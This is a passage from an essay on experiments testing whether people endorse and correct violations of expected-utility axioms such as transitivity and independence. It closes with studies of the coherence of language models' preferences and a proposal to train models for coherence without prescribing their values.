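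Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Violations of the sure-thing principle again persisted after people were given the arguments for it, so the earlier result wasn't due to a tiny sample or imaginary money. But people may ignore an argument because they don't understand it. To address this, in a 2017 experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, Eli trained people to understand three rules: the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's defence of the usual choices, and a rule that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made Allais's choices, so at least some people who violate independence understand what it says.

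Transitivity got a friendlier reception. In 1969 Tversky found that undergraduates often chose in circles, but endorsed transitivity once he pointed the circles out.

### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict between those rules and their choices. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each saw six rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who had chosen A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay.

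For both transitivity and independence, 83% of people let the rule determine their choices. To check that people weren't accepting any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each, such as one ranking C over A. Only about one person in ten accepted the reversed rules.

The same people then chose between lotteries that had produced violations in earlier studies. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help them do it. They broke the rules they had selected 30% of the time and the rules they had turned down 24% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Finally, they saw each broken rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on independence and its reverse:

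| Rule the person had selected | Conflicts | Changed the lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

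(The remaining cases are mostly people who changed their lotteries and still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. That seems right for transitivity. Nobody changed their lottery choices to fit the reversed transitivity rule in any of the 22 conflicts with it. The evidence for independence is much weaker. Online, people who had selected the reversed rule changed their lottery choices to fit it just as often as people who had selected the real one, so some of them may have been going along with whichever rule was on the screen.

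The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. If violating independence were a mistake that careful thought corrects, we would expect the more reflective people to change their choices to fit the rule more often, but they did so less often.

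Leaving a conflict unresolved is harder to interpret. The person may accept the rule in general but want an exception, or she may just be tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on another of the six rules. Under this rule, someone who picks Cardiff from a list of three cities must still pick it when one of the other two is removed. They found that people treat violations of this rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence that people do so for independence or the other three rules. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out. This could explain many of the unresolved conflicts, though not the choices of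 the people Eli had trained.

### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin and colleagues made independence easier to understand by breaking it into six simpler principles. These principles, together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, imply expected utility theory. One of them is that a choice between gambles shouldn't depend on whether the gambles are described in two stages or by their overall chances.

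In the study, 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and saw the same gambles in several forms. When a student chose differently in two forms, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. When a student's choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they asked whether the student would like to rank the options. After two to four weeks, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole procedure.

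These students became much more coherent. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistent choices between forms fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Most of them apparently didn't think circles absurd beforehand, since 54% had said they could imagine preferring a first pile of prizes to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

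Students violated one principle no less often at the end (14.2% of the time) than at the start (13.9%). Suppose you could turn down a safe investment at 35 and then choose between two others at 50. Under this principle, you should choose the same way at 50 whether or not you ever had the safe investment to turn down. The woman with the Allais ticket rejected something similar when she insisted that what could have happened still mattered. But no single attitude to missed chances explains the students' choices, because about as many became bolder after turning down the safe option as became more cautious.

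When the students were asked why they had revised a choice, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. But the second sounds more like forming a new preference than correcting an error, which is what Infante and colleagues would expect if there was no hidden ranking to recover.

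If reconsidering brings out a person's settled preferences, her final choices should match across the two sessions. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of first answers matched and 77.7% of final answers did. This improvement is small compared with the fall in circles. More than a fifth of the final choices still differed, so a student could repair her preferences one way in the first session and another way a few weeks later.

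### How much the experimenter matters

Benjamin and colleagues knew that students might revise their choices to please them, so they also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed those only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs that conflicted, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone asked again. But the question about a conflicting pair said that the student had chosen one thing in one place "but" another elsewhere, while the question about an agreeing pair had no "but". The comparison therefore can't rule out that students revised because the wording suggested they should.

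Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to make violations easier to defend. They left out the reversed rules, because almost any sensible rule looks attractive beside its opposite. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let participants reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also presented the lotteries so that people could work out what they would have won by choosing differently. Three of the lotteries were:

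| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might choose the second lottery over the first to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might also choose the third over the second, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and the first over the third, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her choices then form a cycle. In a 1991 experiment that used half these sums in pounds, 21% of 100 people chose in exactly this way. Their choices would count as coherent if "€9 after missing €24" were a separate outcome from plain "€9", as "home instead of mountaineering" was for Maurice.

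With these changes, 237 people at the University of Bonn were less keen on the rules. Only 68% wanted choices made for them according to transitivity. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person in the end endorses the rule and changes her lottery choices to fit it, and intentional if she in the end rejects the rule and still breaks it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional (73% for transitivity). They could give only 45% of participants an overall classification. Of these, 52% broke at least one rule intentionally, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 24% never broke a rule.

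Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only the rules they had initially selected, which leaves out anyone who rejected a rule and then broke it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues apply the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share for transitivity falls from 73% to 43%.

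Their preferred method has the opposite bias. A participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, even if she was bored by then or had rejected the rule only because she likes to make her own choices. Her violation counts as a mistake only if she went back and changed something. The person had changed her mind about a rule during the experiment in only 29% of the intentional cases.

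The way the lotteries appeared on the screen strongly affected whether people followed one rule, which says to take the lottery with better chances of better prizes. In the Bonn experiment, 52% of people broke it at least once. When Herweg and colleagues listed each lottery's prizes from smallest to largest, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, none of 112 new participants broke it. Neither format is neutral, since the sorted list draws attention to an advantage that the original display hides. The new format didn't make people more willing to give up circular preferences, though. Among clear cases, 83% of transitivity violations were still intentional.

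### Which axioms people restore

Transitivity has the most support in these experiments. People in Ohio and at Cornell revised most of their cyclic preferences, and regret may have been a reason for the Bonn participants who kept theirs. Independence has less support in nearly every design. Most people say they want to follow it, but when they violate it they often leave the violation uncorrected, and arguments for it have little effect on them. The Cornell students are the main exception, but they were never shown the whole axiom.

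These experiments provide almost no evidence about completeness, because people nearly always had to pick one of the options. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness, as they did continuity. There is one hint in their data, where students refused to rank the options in 160 of the 591 circles they were asked about. In 46% of those cases, the reason they gave was "I don't know which option I prefer", and in 15% it was that the options were equally good. The first answer could reflect a preferential gap or a wish to finish the experiment.

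A fair test of continuity would need a small chance of something terrible, but the worst outcome in the paid experiments was winning nothing. Everyone in them presumably wanted more money, so nobody had to give up a deeply held value to become coherent. A student who swaps one lottery for another risks only a few dollars, so her willingness to swap is poor evidence that Sartre's student should, or would, rank staying with his mother against going to war.

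### Do more coherent language models agree?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, enough to estimate a whole utility function and compare it with another model's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two briefly described outcomes. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then estimated the utilities that best predicted the answers. The answers of more capable models fitted a utility function better, and those models' utilities were more alike.

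This result could arise because coherence leads agents to the same values, but similar training is a simpler explanation. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and then train them further to be helpful and inoffensive in similar ways. A more capable model may just learn more thoroughly from this training. Two pupils who memorize the same textbook will each be consistent and will agree with each other, but they would have learned different answers from a different textbook. To find out whether coherence itself produces agreement, we would have to compare equally coherent models with very different training. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. At least some of a model's values therefore depend on what its developers train it to prefer.

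Their method also makes models' preferences look more complete than they may be. Because a model has to answer A or B, its answers can't show that it leaves the two options unranked. If it always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent.

### One model, several sets of preferences

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. When it reasoned first, it chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by which was worth more on average.

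They then changed the wording of the prompt. The model never gambled when prompted to show mild fear, but it gambled more when prompted to show anger, even when the gamble paid less on average than the sure sum. The researchers also induced emotions by directly altering the model's internal activity, which had smaller and less reliable effects. Both methods reduced the model's compliance with the axioms only modestly.

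This is better evidence about agreement than the similarity between different companies' models, because the training data stayed the same. A few words in the prompt could make one model timid or reckless while leaving it only slightly less coherent than before. The fear may have belonged to a character the model was playing and not been a preference of its own, but then the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured may also belong to a character, the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play.

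*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes similar effects found by other researchers. One study made models' spending choices much less consistent by telling them to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist, and another found that models differ from one another in their moral choices. Most of these results come from models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models may well be more coherent, since violations became smaller from one generation to the next in earlier tests, but greater coherence wouldn't show whether models agree with one another for any reason other than similar training.

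### Training for coherence alone

Andrews, an economist, proposes training models to be coherent without telling them what to prefer. Developers usually need people to label answers as good or bad, but they can check coherence by comparing a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread in each of two weeks:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the model buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
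| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In each week, the model could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left over. It therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function that favours more food fits both choices. To measure how serious the conflict is, we shrink both budgets by the same proportion until it disappears. This happens at 80% of the original budgets, so the score is 0.8 and the penalty in training would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

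The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if an agent's purchases pass every check of this kind, some utility function fits them all. Andrews describes similar penalties for probabilities that don't add up and for investments that don't fit any combination of beliefs and utilities. Simple versions of the spending test may be too easy to be useful in training. GPT-3.5, an old model, already averaged above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments, though it chose between only two goods and faced few different budgets. Andrews suggests using more goods and many more questions.

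The proposal is useful partly because it doesn't specify which preferences a model should have, and Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and utilities. The penalty could break a circle like the traveller's at any point, so the model's other training would have to determine where. A model with the cruel agent's preferences about the sick stranger would start with a penalty of zero, so the penalty would not push those preferences to change.
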